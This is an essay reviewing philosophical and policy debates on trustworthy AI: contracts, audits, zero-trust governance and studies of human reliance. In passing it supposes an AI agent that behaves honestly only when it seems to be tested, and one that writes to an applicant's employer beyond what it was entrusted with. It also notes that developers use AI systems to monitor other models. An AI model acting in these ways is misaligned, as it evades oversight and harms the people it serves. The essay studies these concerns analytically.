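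Some philosophers argue that a gap in responsibility already exists, whatever people call the machines. Andreas Matthias holds that it would be unfair to blame developers for a system that learns and acts beyond their control. Ryan replies that companies must answer for their products, even when those products behave unexpectedly, and that it would be absurd for a carmaker to disclaim responsibility for a crash because the fault lay in the car's own decision-making. If liability makes developers more cautious and slows them down, Ryan accepts this. Joanna Bryson, whose argument Freiman summarises, adds that institutions are also complex and autonomous, yet the law holds them to account, often using records of who did what.

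Freiman describes a plausible mechanism but doesn't measure how often responsibility shifts in this way. The AI Act draws on the guidelines and still places the duties on providers and deployers, which suggests that responsibility need not shift. The danger is probably greater in advertising and everyday speech, where no legal text names the responsible party.

Ryan and Hatherley would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". Freiman doubts that this will happen, because the phrase is already everywhere in policy, and he considers correcting people a poor use of limited resources. He would rather see ethicists study who holds power over AI and why some communities distrust it. Deroy (2023), in *The Ethics of Terminology*, is less willing to accept the phrase. Deroy rejects the idea that ethics can move forward without clarifying its terms, and also the defence that officials are merely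 adopting the public's own view of AI. Deroy argues that defenders exaggerate the evidence for that view and that the public's beliefs about AI may not even be consistent. Official documents could then be helping to create the beliefs they supposedly reflect.

### Trustworthiness from function

One reply holds that a thing is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to meet its obligations, and that this does not depend on good will, a commitment or moral responsibility. A machine's obligations come from its function, which is set partly by what its designers intended and partly by history. The heart's function, for example, is to pump blood because pumping blood kept earlier animals alive, which is why hearts still exist. When design and history conflict, history takes priority. Suppose a company designs a cancer detector to ignore the most common tumours. Even though it works as intended,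 it is an untrustworthy cancer detector, because people keep making cancer detectors in order to find tumours.

The account appeals to defenders of the principle lists because it gives a reason for including a requirement, which is that the system's function calls for it. Without such a reason, the lists look like collections of good things. A credit-scoring model would have to give applicants an explanation because they need to know how to improve their chances. A cancer detector might have to explain less to patients if the details would mean nothing to them.

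But knives and hearts have functions too, and nobody feels betrayed by a blunt knife. "Obligation" here means little more than a standard of proper working, so on this reply AI can still be called "trustworthy", but the word loses the link with betrayal that the critics had in mind. It is also unclear whose benefit counts. Banks keep using scoring models largely because the models make lending more profitable. If a technology's function depends on why it stays in use, the scoring model's function may be to serve the lender, and a duty to explain refusals would have to come from elsewhere, such as the law.

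### A separate notion for AI

Other philosophers concede that AI cannot earn the kind of trust people place in each other, and propose a second kind. They reject an assumption behind all three premises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers would agree that trust in governments or AI makes sense only if it shares important features with trust between people. The second kind keeps some of these features. Both kinds start from reliability, require something ethical in addition, and offer some assurance to a person at risk. Between people, the ethical part may be good will or a sense of obligation. For AI it consists of properties such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy, which the people who build and run the system have to supply.

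Supporters of this reply argue that "reliable AI" leaves too much out. For example, a skin cancer detector might do very well in tests but much worse on dark skin, because its training images included few examples of it. Ryan could answer that the detector is unreliable for those patients. That answer works for accuracy but not for everything on the lists. A credit scoring model could be reliable, predicting repayment equally well for every group, while refused applicants still get no reasons and no way to appeal.

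The reply gives "trustworthy AI" a coherent meaning, so Metzinger's word "nonsense" goes too far. The reply does less to address Deroy's concern, because a customer who sees "trustworthy" on a product has no way of knowing that the word has a special meaning.

### Choosing a concept of trust

People already talk about trusting a navigation app or a phone battery. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (Viehoff, 2023) therefore treats the dispute as a problem of conceptual engineering, in which philosophers ask what a concept is for and choose the version that serves that purpose best. It describes several accounts that take talk of trusting technology literally. C. Thi Nguyen defines trust as relying on something without questioning whether it will hold, so people can trust climbing ropes and even the ground. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues define a simple form of trust as relying on a system without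 planning to check its abilities further. In Philip Nickel's account, people trust a system when they give it discretion over something valuable and expect it to serve its purpose.

These accounts deny the first premise, since they don't use betrayal to separate trust from reliance. Some of their implications are strange. Kant's neighbours would have trusted him as soon as they stopped wondering whether he would appear. A loan officer who accepts every score without looking would trust the model on Ferrario and colleagues' account, although her behaviour would count as automation bias under the AI Act. Nickel's account fits the bank example better. The applicant expects the model to do its job, but blames its designers if it fails. This largely answers Freiman, because people can then speak of trusting a machine without holding the machine responsible.

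Viehoff thinks either concept would do if everyone understood it in the same way. Because they don't, the narrow concept also restricts distrust to people and institutions, a drawback its supporters tend to overlook. If a scoring model cannot be trustworthy, an applicant who calls it untrustworthy makes the same mistake as the bank that advertises it as trustworthy. She could call it unreliable or say that she distrusts the bank, but she may have no figures on the model's reliability and may not know who built it. "I don't trust it" is useful as a warning for someone in her position, and more precise language doesn't seem worth giving that up.

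### Whether AI agents change the argument

Ryan and Hatherley wrote in 2020, and Ryan restricted the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for limited tasks. The AI agents of 2026 fit that description less well. An AI agent chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out with software tools, and its developers may also have trained it to follow written values. Suppose the bank uses such an agent to collect documents from loan applicants and answer their questions.

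Baier's account of entrusting fits this agent much better than it fits a scoring formula, because the agent has discretion. If it writes to an applicant's employer about her debts to complete her file faster, it has gone beyond what she entrusted to it, much like the babysitter with the purple paint.

It is harder to say whether it can have good will. Ryan describes an AI system's emotional reactions as pre-defined and programmed, which poorly describes an agent whose developers cannot list its responses in advance. But Ryan's main reason is that nothing matters to the system, and an ability to plan doesn't settle whether anything does. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *In AI We Trust*, suggests reading Ryan's conclusion as "not yet", in case developers one day build a conscious AI. The philosopher Karen Jones, one of the main defenders of the good-will account, allowed for this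 possibility in 1996 when she wrote that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Potter's example of the employer becomes more relevant with agents, even for readers who think that machines have no feelings. One agent might treat applicants honestly in all circumstances, and another only when its situation resembles a test. Both would have the same record under observation, as a decent employer and a frightened one do, but they would behave differently once the monitoring stopped. Asking why a system behaves well is therefore partly asking what it will do next, and a reliability score from supervised trials may not predict that.

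Agents also make it somewhat harder to defend the claim that AI makes no commitments. If the bank's agent tells an applicant that it will submit her file by Friday, the exchange somewhat resembles the lunch plans in Hawley's example, and she might reasonably feel betrayed if it doesn't. But the promise is better understood as the bank's own, made through its software, because the agent cannot compensate her for losing the house and the bank could replace it with another model overnight.

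The premise about responsibility changes least when the system is an agent rather than a scoring model. Agents are harder to predict, and unpredictability was Matthias's reason for excusing developers. But the bank knew agents were harder to predict when it let one write to its customers, and it could have had a clerk do the job instead.

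## The view that trustworthiness is keeping stated, testable commitments

A scoring model cannot commit itself to anything, so Hawley's account of trust seems to leave it out. But a bank can commit to how its model will behave, and others can check whether it does. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) build a definition of trustworthy AI on this idea. They call the expected behaviour a contract, borrowing from Hawley and from later philosophical work on "contractual trust". A contract doesn't have to be a legal document, and users may assume one that nobody has written down, so Jacovi and colleagues urge developers to state their contracts openly. In their account, the developer is obliged to keep the contract, so the machine does not need to have good will.

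### Contracts and warranted trust

The definitions involve a person H, a model M and a contract C:

- M is trustworthy to C if it is capable of maintaining C.
- H trusts M to C if H perceives M as trustworthy to C and accepts vulnerability to M's actions.
- H's trust is warranted if M's trustworthiness causes it. This holds if someone could, at least in theory, change H's trust by changing M's ability to maintain C.
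- H distrusts M if H perceives M as not trustworthy to C and therefore does not accept vulnerability to M's actions. The distrust is warranted if M's lack of trustworthiness causes it.

Trust in this sense requires H to recognise a risk. A loan officer who follows the model might approve someone who defaults, or deny an applicant a loan she deserves. An officer who thought the model could not be wrong would be using it without trusting it.

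The causal condition is the most distinctive part of the account. Suppose a software company sells the bank an accurate model with an attractive interface, and the officer trusts the scores because of the interface. The model is good, so her trust will not disappoint her, but it is still unwarranted because she would trust a bad model just as much with the same interface. Jacovi and colleagues cite a medical tool whose interface could raise doctors' confidence without significantly improving their accuracy.

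They propose a test for telling the two kinds of trust apart:

1. Measure how much people trust the model.
2. Change its real trustworthiness, for instance by handicapping it or by replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

The more their trust changes as a result, the more of it was warranted.

Warranted trust can come from a model's reasoning or from its results. An officer could read the simple three-weight formula and check whether it treats income and debt as her experience suggests it should. If the model were too large to read, she would have to rely on its record, as patients trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. A record is good evidence only if the past cases resemble future ones.

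### Two contracts for the loan model

Suppose the bank's contract states that fewer than 3 percent of approved applicants will default. Once the bank has defined a default and chosen a period, such as one year, anyone with access to the records can check whether the contract was met. If the bank approves 2,000 applicants and 50 of them default within the year, the rate is 2.5 percent, and the model has met the contract for that year.

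It takes more evidence to show that the model can keep the contract. If each borrower approved by a slightly worse model had a 3 percent chance of defaulting, the bank should expect 60 defaults among 2,000 borrowers, with a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 7.6. It would see 50 or fewer by luck in roughly one year in ten. This calculation assumes that borrowers default independently, which they don't in a recession.

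The bank could also test whether its officers' trust is warranted. In a trial on old applications, it could replace the model, without telling the officers, with a version that would have let defaults reach 8 percent, and count how often they overrule it. If they accept its scores as readily as before, their trust must come from something other than the model's performance, such as habit or the screen's design.

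Now suppose the contract is "treats applicants with dignity". Applicants may well care more about this than about the default rate, but nothing in the bank's records would show whether the model had broken it. The test fails at step 2, because nobody knows how to make a scoring model measurably less respectful. The bank could instead offer narrower contracts, such as promising that every refused applicant will get the main reason within a week and can discuss it with a member of staff. Outsiders could check both promises, but the bank could keep them and still humiliate people, for example by having a bored employee read the reason from a script. Jacovi and colleagues describe a similar gap for fairness, where each formal measure captures only one aspect of what society expects.

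### What the account gains and leaves out

On this account it makes little sense to call a model trustworthy without saying what for. The scoring model could be trustworthy on defaults but untrustworthy on explanations, just as a word processor may be reliable for short letters but crash on long documents. Even a model that is right only half the time overall can be useful. If it is right about 80 percent of salaried applicants and 20 percent of an equally large group of self-employed ones, an officer who knows this can use its scores for salaried applicants and rightly distrust the rest.

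However, the definitions don't specify which contracts a model ought to keep. The contract on loan defaults protects the bank, which could satisfy it by rejecting all slightly doubtful applicants, including many who would have repaid. Jacovi and colleagues suggest the EU's requirements as a source of useful contracts. Their account therefore makes the principle lists more exact but does not replace them.

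For some decisions, nobody could write the right contract in advance. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm approaching. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. That path has no tree cover, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures her head. The tool did what it was supposed to do, but she might have done better to wait, turn back or ask a more experienced hiker. Benk and Sokol accept that matching trust to trustworthiness is useful when the goals and options are known. An officer predicting repayment mostly knows both. Someone asking a chatbot whether to buy a house is closer to the hiker, because the conversation may change what she wants and therefore what counts as good advice.

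### Claims that outsiders can check

Jacovi and colleagues focus mainly on one person and one model. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar idea to the organisations that build AI. By 2020, more than 80 of these organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders could rarely tell whether they followed them. Brundage and colleagues compare this with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because laws, technologies and institutions keep flying safe, not because it advertises its commitment to safety.

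They want developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements on which evidence and arguments can bear. Their examples range from "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" to a promise to act broadly in line with society's interests, which is about as hard to check as the promise of dignity. Absolute proof is usually out of reach, so they look for evidence that makes a claim more or less likely. They discuss ten mechanisms for producing it, including these three:

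- **Audits by third parties.** Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret, such as personal data. An independent auditor can examine it in confidence and report whether the developer's claims are accurate.
- **Incident sharing.** Developers publish cases in which their systems caused harm or could have done so. The developer that reports a failure bears the embarrassment while everyone else learns from it, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that a neutral body collect the reports and remove the names.
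- **Hardware evidence.** In remote attestation, a computer uses a secret key, kept in isolated memory for instance, to sign a measurement of the software it is running. An outsider can check the signature and confirm which version is in use. A secure enclave is a walled-off part of a computer that protects data and programs even if an intruder controls the rest.

Each mechanism supports only certain claims. With remote attestation, a regulator could confirm that the bank is running the model the auditors examined, but not that the model is fair. Researchers have also found ways to break some secure enclaves. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

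A test in August 2026 combined an outside evaluation with hardware evidence. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused prompts from an established set of safety tests. Brundage had launched AVERI that January on the principle that AI companies shouldn't grade their own homework, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) puts it. Both sides first approved the code, with hardware attestation to confirm what would run. The encrypted prompts and the model's weights then entered a secure enclave at Google, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Google therefore could not prepare the model for the questions and did not have to hand over the weights.

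The test showed that a company and an evaluator can each protect their secrets during an evaluation. But AVERI reported its findings to Google in confidence and published no safety score, so the test did not help the public judge Gemini or learn whether it keeps a particular contract.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance to show readers how much an audit can establish. They place best current practice at level 1, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Only at level 4 could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and neither level 3 nor level 4 is feasible yet. They also want findings to lapse when the facts behind them change, since a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

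Recent disputes show how much outside evaluations depend on the terms of access. In October 2026, Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* summarised a Reuters report that both companies had tried to control what outside evaluators published. OpenAI said it made its cuts to protect confidential information. In December, Apollo Research, which OpenAI had invited to examine its training process, complained that OpenAI had narrowed the assessment to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

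### Whether people's trust follows accuracy

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran experiments that resemble the test Jacovi and colleagues proposed, except that they compared groups of people given better or worse assistants. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often it changed the participant's mind. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

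| Experiment | Feedback after each answer? | Persuaded by an assistant with a perfect record | Persuaded by an assistant that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 (420 people) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 (420 people) | No | 38% | 48% |

The third experiment is the most informative because the researchers assigned feedback at random. The figures in the table cover the participants who held conversations; the others saw only a one-line hint. With feedback, people relied much more on the good assistant than on the bad one. Without it, they relied slightly more on the bad one, though the difference was not statistically significant.

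Feedback did not protect people when a usually accurate assistant was wrong. The last question in the third experiment was one the participant had already answered correctly, with 95 percent confidence on average, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Two-thirds of those who had learned that their assistant was accurate gave up their correct answer because of its argument.

A fourth experiment, with 386 people, suggests that trust in AI starts high. In the first conversation, before the assistants had any track record, they won 83 percent of their disagreements with participants, compared with 50 percent for human advisers.

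These results warrant some caution. Most of the participants in the first three experiments were young psychology students, and they lost nothing by answering wrongly. Jacovi and colleagues would probably conclude that the experiments measured reliance rather than trust, since nobody was vulnerable. People might take more care if their own money were at stake.

*Learning to Trust* (2026) also found that people learn well from feedback. Participants saw only how confident an AI was in an answer, guessed whether the answer was right, and found out immediately. They improved even when the AI was systematically overconfident, and even when higher confidence meant it was more likely to be wrong.

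Loan officers rarely get feedback of this kind. They may learn about a default a year after the decision, and they never learn whether an applicant they refused would have repaid. An officer's own experience is therefore unlikely to make her trust warranted. She would do better to rely on an audit of the default contract, if the auditor had proper access.

### Healthy distrust

Even a well-audited model may not deserve the trust of everyone it affects. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined system that estimates people's risk of future illness. Independent agencies have certified that it meets various requirements, and a health insurer uses it to raise premiums or refuse cover. Paaßen and colleagues think a customer could be justified in distrusting it. The insurer makes more money if the system overestimates her risk, and she cannot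 see how the system works. She may also believe that no machine should make such a decision.

She distrusts how the insurer uses the system, and might not object if her doctor used the same system to plan check-ups. She also didn't choose to use it. Paaßen and colleagues draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who distinguished a risk, which people choose to take, from a danger, which comes from outside. The insurer takes a risk by using the system, but the customer faces a danger. Since Luhmann linked trust only to risk, they conclude that expecting her to trust the system is meaningless.

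Peters and Visser (2023) had already argued in *The Importance of Distrust in AI* that some distrust is useful alongside trust, because it keeps people from relying on systems too much. Paaßen and colleagues go further, since the customer in their example may be right to distrust a system that makes no mistakes.

Jacovi and colleagues have difficulty describing her distrust. By their definition it is not warranted, because the system's failure to keep a contract did not cause it. They classify trust that rests on the developer as indirect trust between people and leave it out of their model. In practice, trust in the developer and trust in the AI are hard to separate. The research review *Trust in AI* (2024) reports that distrust of whoever uses an AI carries over to the AI itself.

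Defenders of contracts can reply that the customer is asking for commitments nobody has made to her. If she suspects that the insurer inflates her risk, an auditor can compare the predicted illnesses with those that customers later develop. If she fears that the insurer will use the score for other purposes, the insurer can promise not to and let outsiders inspect its records. Once the insurer has its own contracts to keep, evidence can support or refute her suspicions. This also helps people who have good reasons for suspicion but no means of investigating. Paaßen and colleagues admit that healthy distrust takes knowledge and resources that many people lack, and that those who do distrust a system may have to put up with it anyway.

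The reply works better against suspicions about what the insurer is doing than against objections to the insurer's purpose. Suppose the estimates are accurate, the insurer keeps every promise it has made, and it openly charges people more when they are likely to fall ill. An audit would then confirm the practice the customer objects to. A law against pricing cover by predicted illness might give her a reason to trust the system, but more evidence about the system would not.

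## The view that AI should get no trust by default

The insurance customer withholds her trust because of her own situation. Some writers argue that everyone should start without trust in AI and extend it only as far as current evidence supports. They borrow the phrase "zero trust" from network security. Some apply it to finished products, others to each phase of an AI project, and others to the companies that build AI.

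### Questioning a product after release

A buyer's acceptance tests give evidence about a system on the day of delivery. In *AI Assurance for the Public*, Laplante and Kuhn (2022) ask how anyone can assure the public that a credit-scoring system is unbiased, even after it has passed substantial acceptance tests. They propose continuing the checks for as long as the system is in use.

Changes in the world can make this necessary even if the model stays the same. Suppose the bank's model is wrong about 5 percent of salaried applicants and 15 percent of self-employed ones, and the specification allows 8 percent overall. When one applicant in ten is self-employed, the overall error rate is 6 percent and the model passes. If a local factory closes and the self-employed share rises to four in ten, the error rate rises to 9 percent and the model fails.

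Laplante and Voas (2022), in *Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence?*, had called earlier that year for continuous questioning of any critical product or service based on AI. In their summary of the article, Tidjon and Khomh name overhead as the drawback. Laplante and Voas treat two opposed mottoes as one when they call their proposal "a zero-trust or trust, but verify approach to AI". If a monthly test at the bank came late, only zero trust would leave the loan officers without scores. Laplante and Kuhn's phrase, "trust but verify continuously", fits the proposal better.

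Wylde (2023), in *New Norms for AI*, puts verification before trust, as zero trust requires. Wylde starts from Mayer and colleagues' account of trust, in which people form a positive expectation, assess the other party, and only then accept vulnerability. Users of AI tend to skip the assessment, and zero trust would restore it. Wylde also argues that technical standards take so long to write that they may be outdated on publication, whereas organisations could adopt zero trust as a norm at once. The European standards are late, which supports the point about delay. But Wylde mainly has in mind verifying identity, which establishes less than a standard for accuracy or oversight would. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents, calling checks on who is asking "necessary but insufficient".

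Continuous checking also needs someone to do it. Wylde considered checking AI output well beyond human capabilities and suggested that AI might help. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress in October 2026 that leading developers now rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor and restrain the models they are testing. Strictly applied, zero trust would also require a check on the monitoring system, and then on whatever checks the monitor, but at some point the developer has to depend on something it has not verified.

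The theory is still fairly undeveloped. In *From Trust-by-Design to Continuous Trust in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Fettke and Reisig (2026) argue that proving a system correct does not give outsiders enough reason to trust it, because the people in it make mistakes, break rules and sometimes cheat, and its devices fail. Outsiders therefore need grounds for trust for as long as the system runs. Fettke and Reisig work through the example of a company's refund department but leave the formal theory and the necessary software tools for later.

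### Tidjon and Khomh's two models

Tidjon and Khomh start their checks much earlier, while developers are still building the system. They first describe how trust in AI could work, with five components: a person, an AI system, a set of principles, a policy, and EthicsOps. The principles are values such as fairness, and the policy turns them into rules for a particular project. EthicsOps means continuously enforcing the principles throughout the project. The name resembles DevOps, in which the same team writes, releases and runs software.

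At the bank, the principle might be fairness, and the policy might limit the gap in approval rates between two groups to five percentage points. Under EthicsOps, the bank would measure this gap in its historical records, in the trained model, and every month after release. This is more demanding than the EU's assessment list, which a team could fill in only once.

Their second model assumes no trust at the outset. It adds policy decision points and policy enforcement points, the two components of a zero trust network, to every phase of the project. A network gateway asks whether this person may open this file. Tidjon and Khomh's gates would also ask whether the AI system has the properties that make it trustworthy. After reviewing existing work on the subject, they list 12:

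- transparency
- privacy
- fairness
- security
- safety
- responsibility
- accountability
- explainability
- well-being
- human rights
- inclusiveness
- sustainability

The idea is attractive because it gives the principles some force. Metzinger feared that ethics would serve as decoration, as a statement of values on a company's website easily can. A gate that blocks a model until it passes a fairness test avoids this, provided that the test is good and nobody can bypass the gate.

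### One request to retrain the loan model

The bank's model is two years old, and a data scientist wants to retrain it on last year's loans. With Tidjon and Khomh's gates in place, her request might go as follows:

1. She submits the training job. An enforcement point holds it and asks for a decision.
2. The policy engine checks who she is, whether her laptop is up to date, and whether her work calls for these records. The bank's own files contain the answers.
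3. The engine turns to the 12 properties. For each one it needs a value that it can compare with a rule, such as "gap in approval rates: 4 points; limit: 5 points; pass".
4. If everything passes, the enforcement point gives the job access to last year's records and to nothing else, and withdraws the access when training ends.
5. The retrained model arrives at the next gate, before release, and the engine goes through the properties again.

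If p₁ to p₁₂ stand for the verdicts on the 12 properties, and ∧ means "and", the strictest version of the engine's rule is:

allow = identity ∧ device ∧ task ∧ p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ … ∧ p₁₂

A computer can evaluate this only if every term has a value. Suppose nobody has found a way to compute the verdict on well-being. The bank could refuse all requests until somebody does, which would end the project. It could leave well-being out of the calculation, but then the property would be on the list and have no effect. Or it could ask an ethics officer to decide and let the engine read her signature. This last option is probably the sensible one, but the gate then depends on trust in the officer, whose judgement the engine cannot check.

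Another difficulty is that the retrained model does not exist yet at step 3, so the engine can examine only the old model, the records and the plan. The data scientist may want to retrain the old model because it treats one group unfairly, and a rule that rejects requests concerning unfair models would block that repair. Having gates at every phase makes it possible to check different properties at different gates, but the bank would still have to decide for itself which properties matter at each one.

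Even a complete set of tests would make mistakes. Suppose each of the 12 tests wrongly fails a sound model 5 percent of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance that a sound model passes all 12 is 0.95¹², or about 54 percent. If it must pass all 12 at each of five gates, the chance falls to 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 percent, so nearly every sound project would get stuck at least once. The bank could make the tests more lenient, but then more bad models would get through. The ordinary checks in step 2 are much less prone to such errors because they have clear answers, such as whether a laptop has the latest security update.

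### Which of the 12 properties have a usable measure

Tidjon and Khomh name metrics for only six of their twelve properties: transparency, privacy, fairness, security, explainability and sustainability. The measures in the table are examples of what the bank might give its policy engine.

| Property | Do Tidjon and Khomh name a metric? | What could the bank measure? | Could an engine use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
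| Sustainability | Yes | Electricity for each training run | Yes, once the bank sets a budget |
| Privacy | Yes | How often an attacker can tell whether a borrower's record was in the training data | Yes, with a limit |
| Security | Yes | Share of known attacks that succeed | Yes, but only for known attacks |
| Fairness | Yes | Gap in approval rates or in error rates | Yes, after the bank chooses which gap |
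| Explainability | Yes | How often a short explanation correctly predicts the model's decision | Partly, since applicants may still not understand it |
| Transparency | Yes | Share of the required documents that exist | Partly, since the documents may be useless |
| Safety | No | Share of loans that leave borrowers unable to pay their rent | Yes, if the bank defines the harms and follows up its borrowers |
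| Accountability | No | Whether the logs are complete and a named manager answers for the model | Partly |
| Inclusiveness | No | Share of applicants the model cannot score, for instance because they have never borrowed | Partly |
| Responsibility | No | Little beyond the name of the same manager | No |
| Well-being | No | Nothing that covers it as a whole | No |
| Human rights | No | Nothing that covers them as a whole | No |

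So an engine could use measures of sustainability, privacy, security, fairness and probably safety, as long as people first choose each measure and its limit. It could use partial stand-ins for explainability, transparency, accountability and inclusiveness. Responsibility, well-being and human rights have no usable measure.

The missing metric for safety seems to be an oversight, since engineers in other fields have long counted accidents and failures. Respect for human rights is harder to measure. Whether a refusal violates an applicant's rights can depend on the bank's reasons, its alternatives and how a court weighs them, and much of that is unknown when the data scientist submits her job.

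The partial measures also carry a risk. If the engine scores transparency by counting documents, the team will produce more of them, and a model could pass the gate with a score of 100 percent even though no applicant, officer or auditor understands it.

### What VeriDeep and DeepZ establish

Tidjon and Khomh cite existing verification tools, among them VeriDeep and DeepZ. These address narrower questions than most of the 12 properties raise.

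VeriDeep concerns the integrity of a neural network, meaning that nobody has altered it. At the gate before release, the bank could use such a check to confirm that the model going into service is the one it tested. As with remote attestation, this would not show that the model is fair.

DeepZ is a tool for certifying robustness. An engineer picks one input and a small range around it, and DeepZ tries to prove that every input in the range gets the same decision. A person can do this by hand for the bank's simple formula. Suppose €100 of extra income adds half a point, €100 of extra debt takes off one point, and the bank lends at 600. An applicant scores 612, but her income may be wrong by up to €500 and her debts by up to €300. At worst she loses 5 × 0.5 + 3 × 1 = 5.5 points and scores 606.5, so her approval is robust to errors of this size. An applicant with 604 points could fall to 598.5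 with the same errors, so the bank could not certify his approval. In a large network, a change passes through many layers of calculation, so engineers need a tool to bound its effect.

The guarantee is local because it covers only small changes to one applicant's figures. If the formula also took 30 points off everyone in a postcode where most residents belong to one ethnic minority, the bank might well still certify every resident's decision as robust to small errors in income and debts. The certificates would show that the bank refuses these residents consistently, without testing whether the postcode penalty is fair.

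### Decision and enforcement points in the wrong place

Tidjon and Khomh also arrange the parts of the gate differently from NIST. In NIST's architecture, Rose and colleagues place the policy engine and the policy administrator in the decision point. Tidjon and Khomh put them in the enforcement point, which appears to reverse the roles. SecurityWeek does the same when it describes NIST's own architecture. NIST's wording may be partly responsible, since NIST often writes "PDP/PEP" as if the two points were one.

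Swapping the labels back fixes most of the error, but an engineer who followed the description literally would still build a different system from NIST's. In NIST's design, the decision point sends commands to the enforcement points over a control plane, a channel separate from the one that carries the data. One decision point can govern many gates, so the bank would write its fairness limit once and apply it to data collection, training and release. If every gate contained its own engine, the bank would have to keep several copies of the policy identical, and an intruder who took over a gate could also change its decisions.

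### Later attempts

Tidjon and Khomh report no implementation and leave the tools to future work. Later proposals have taken up parts of the idea. Robert Campbell's February 2026 preprint, *Zero Trust for AI Systems*, proposes a reference architecture for defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure. It concentrates on security, which was already among the easier properties to measure, and its scope includes the pipelines that deliver training data and the supply chains through which organisations obtain models.

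*Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) comes closer to checking a project at every phase. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The bank could use one to show a regulator that it had scored an applicant with the approved formula, while keeping both the formula and her records secret. This suits zero trust well, because the regulator would not have to take the bank's word. However, someone must first express the statement as a computation. The method could prove that the gap in approval rates was 4 points, but not that the model "respects human rights", which is too vague to compute.

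All these designs also leave the organisation in charge of its own gates. A bank that wanted to discriminate could write a policy that permits it, and the policy engine would apply that policy to every request.

### Withholding trust from the companies

In August 2023, three US advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, applied zero trust to AI companies themselves. Their *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023) criticises self-regulation and hardly discusses networks or access requests. Accountable Tech (2023) announced it the day before DEF CON, a hacker convention, was due to host what the announcement called the largest AI red-teaming event ever, in which participants try to make models misbehave. The groups thought AI companies were using voluntary efforts and warnings about human extinction to delay binding rules, and they rejected "blind trust in [the companies'] benevolence".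 In Mayer and colleagues' terms, they doubted the companies' benevolence and integrity much more than their ability.

The framework rests on three principles.

Under this view, regulators should first enforce existing law, which doesn't require a new agency or an agreed definition of trustworthy AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act already prohibits US banks from discriminating in lending, whatever software they use. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, can act against deceptive claims about AI and has made companies delete algorithms trained on improperly obtained data.

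The groups want **bright-line rules** banning some practices, including emotion recognition, predictive policing, social scoring, facial recognition in public spaces, and fully automated hiring and firing. They would also bar the dominant cloud companies from owning large commercial AI systems, because those companies control the computers that their rivals need.

**Companies should bear the burden of proof.** At each phase of a system's life, the developer would have to show that the system is not harmful. Today the injured person or an underfunded regulator often has to prove the harm.

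Bright-line rules avoid much of the difficulty that Tidjon and Khomh run into. An inspector enforcing a ban on emotion recognition only has to establish whether the company uses it, not measure well-being or fairness. Some cases can still be debatable, such as whether firing is fully automated when a manager clicks "approve" on 300 automated dismissals in an afternoon. Bans also don't cover permitted uses such as credit scoring, so oversight of those uses has to rely on the burden of proof.

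The groups compare their proposal with the approval of new drugs. A pharmaceutical company tests a compound in animals, asks the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test it in people, runs three phases of clinical trials and then applies to sell it. About one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials wins approval. The groups want AI to follow the same order, with the evidence coming before the sale. They don't necessarily want an "FDA for AI", and they accept that rules for AI must be faster and more flexible. Although their proposal has far less to do with computers than Laplante and Voas's, it is closer to the logic of a zero trust network.

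The best reason for shifting the burden of proof to the developer is that the developer has the evidence. It knows what data it used, which tests it ran and which it stopped running, while an applicant with a letter of refusal knows almost nothing. The developer gains by not looking for harm if the applicant has to prove it, but has a reason to look if it must show that its system does no harm.

The groups also distrust audits that a company carries out itself or buys from a contractor, because such audits tend to strengthen the industry's leaders and burden small firms. This criticism would apply to the EU's treatment of credit scoring, in which the provider assesses its own conformity. For systems already in use, the groups want annual assessments of civil rights and privacy, with independent auditors who have full access to the data.

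### Can a developer prove that a system is harmless?

The burden, taken literally, may be impossible to meet. Suppose an AI system causes serious harm once in 100,000 uses. Testers who try it 100,000 times still have a 37 percent chance of seeing no harm. They would need about 300,000 trials to bring that chance down to 5 percent, and the trials would have to resemble real use. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list everything its customers will do with it, whereas a drug company tests a fixed substance for a stated illness.

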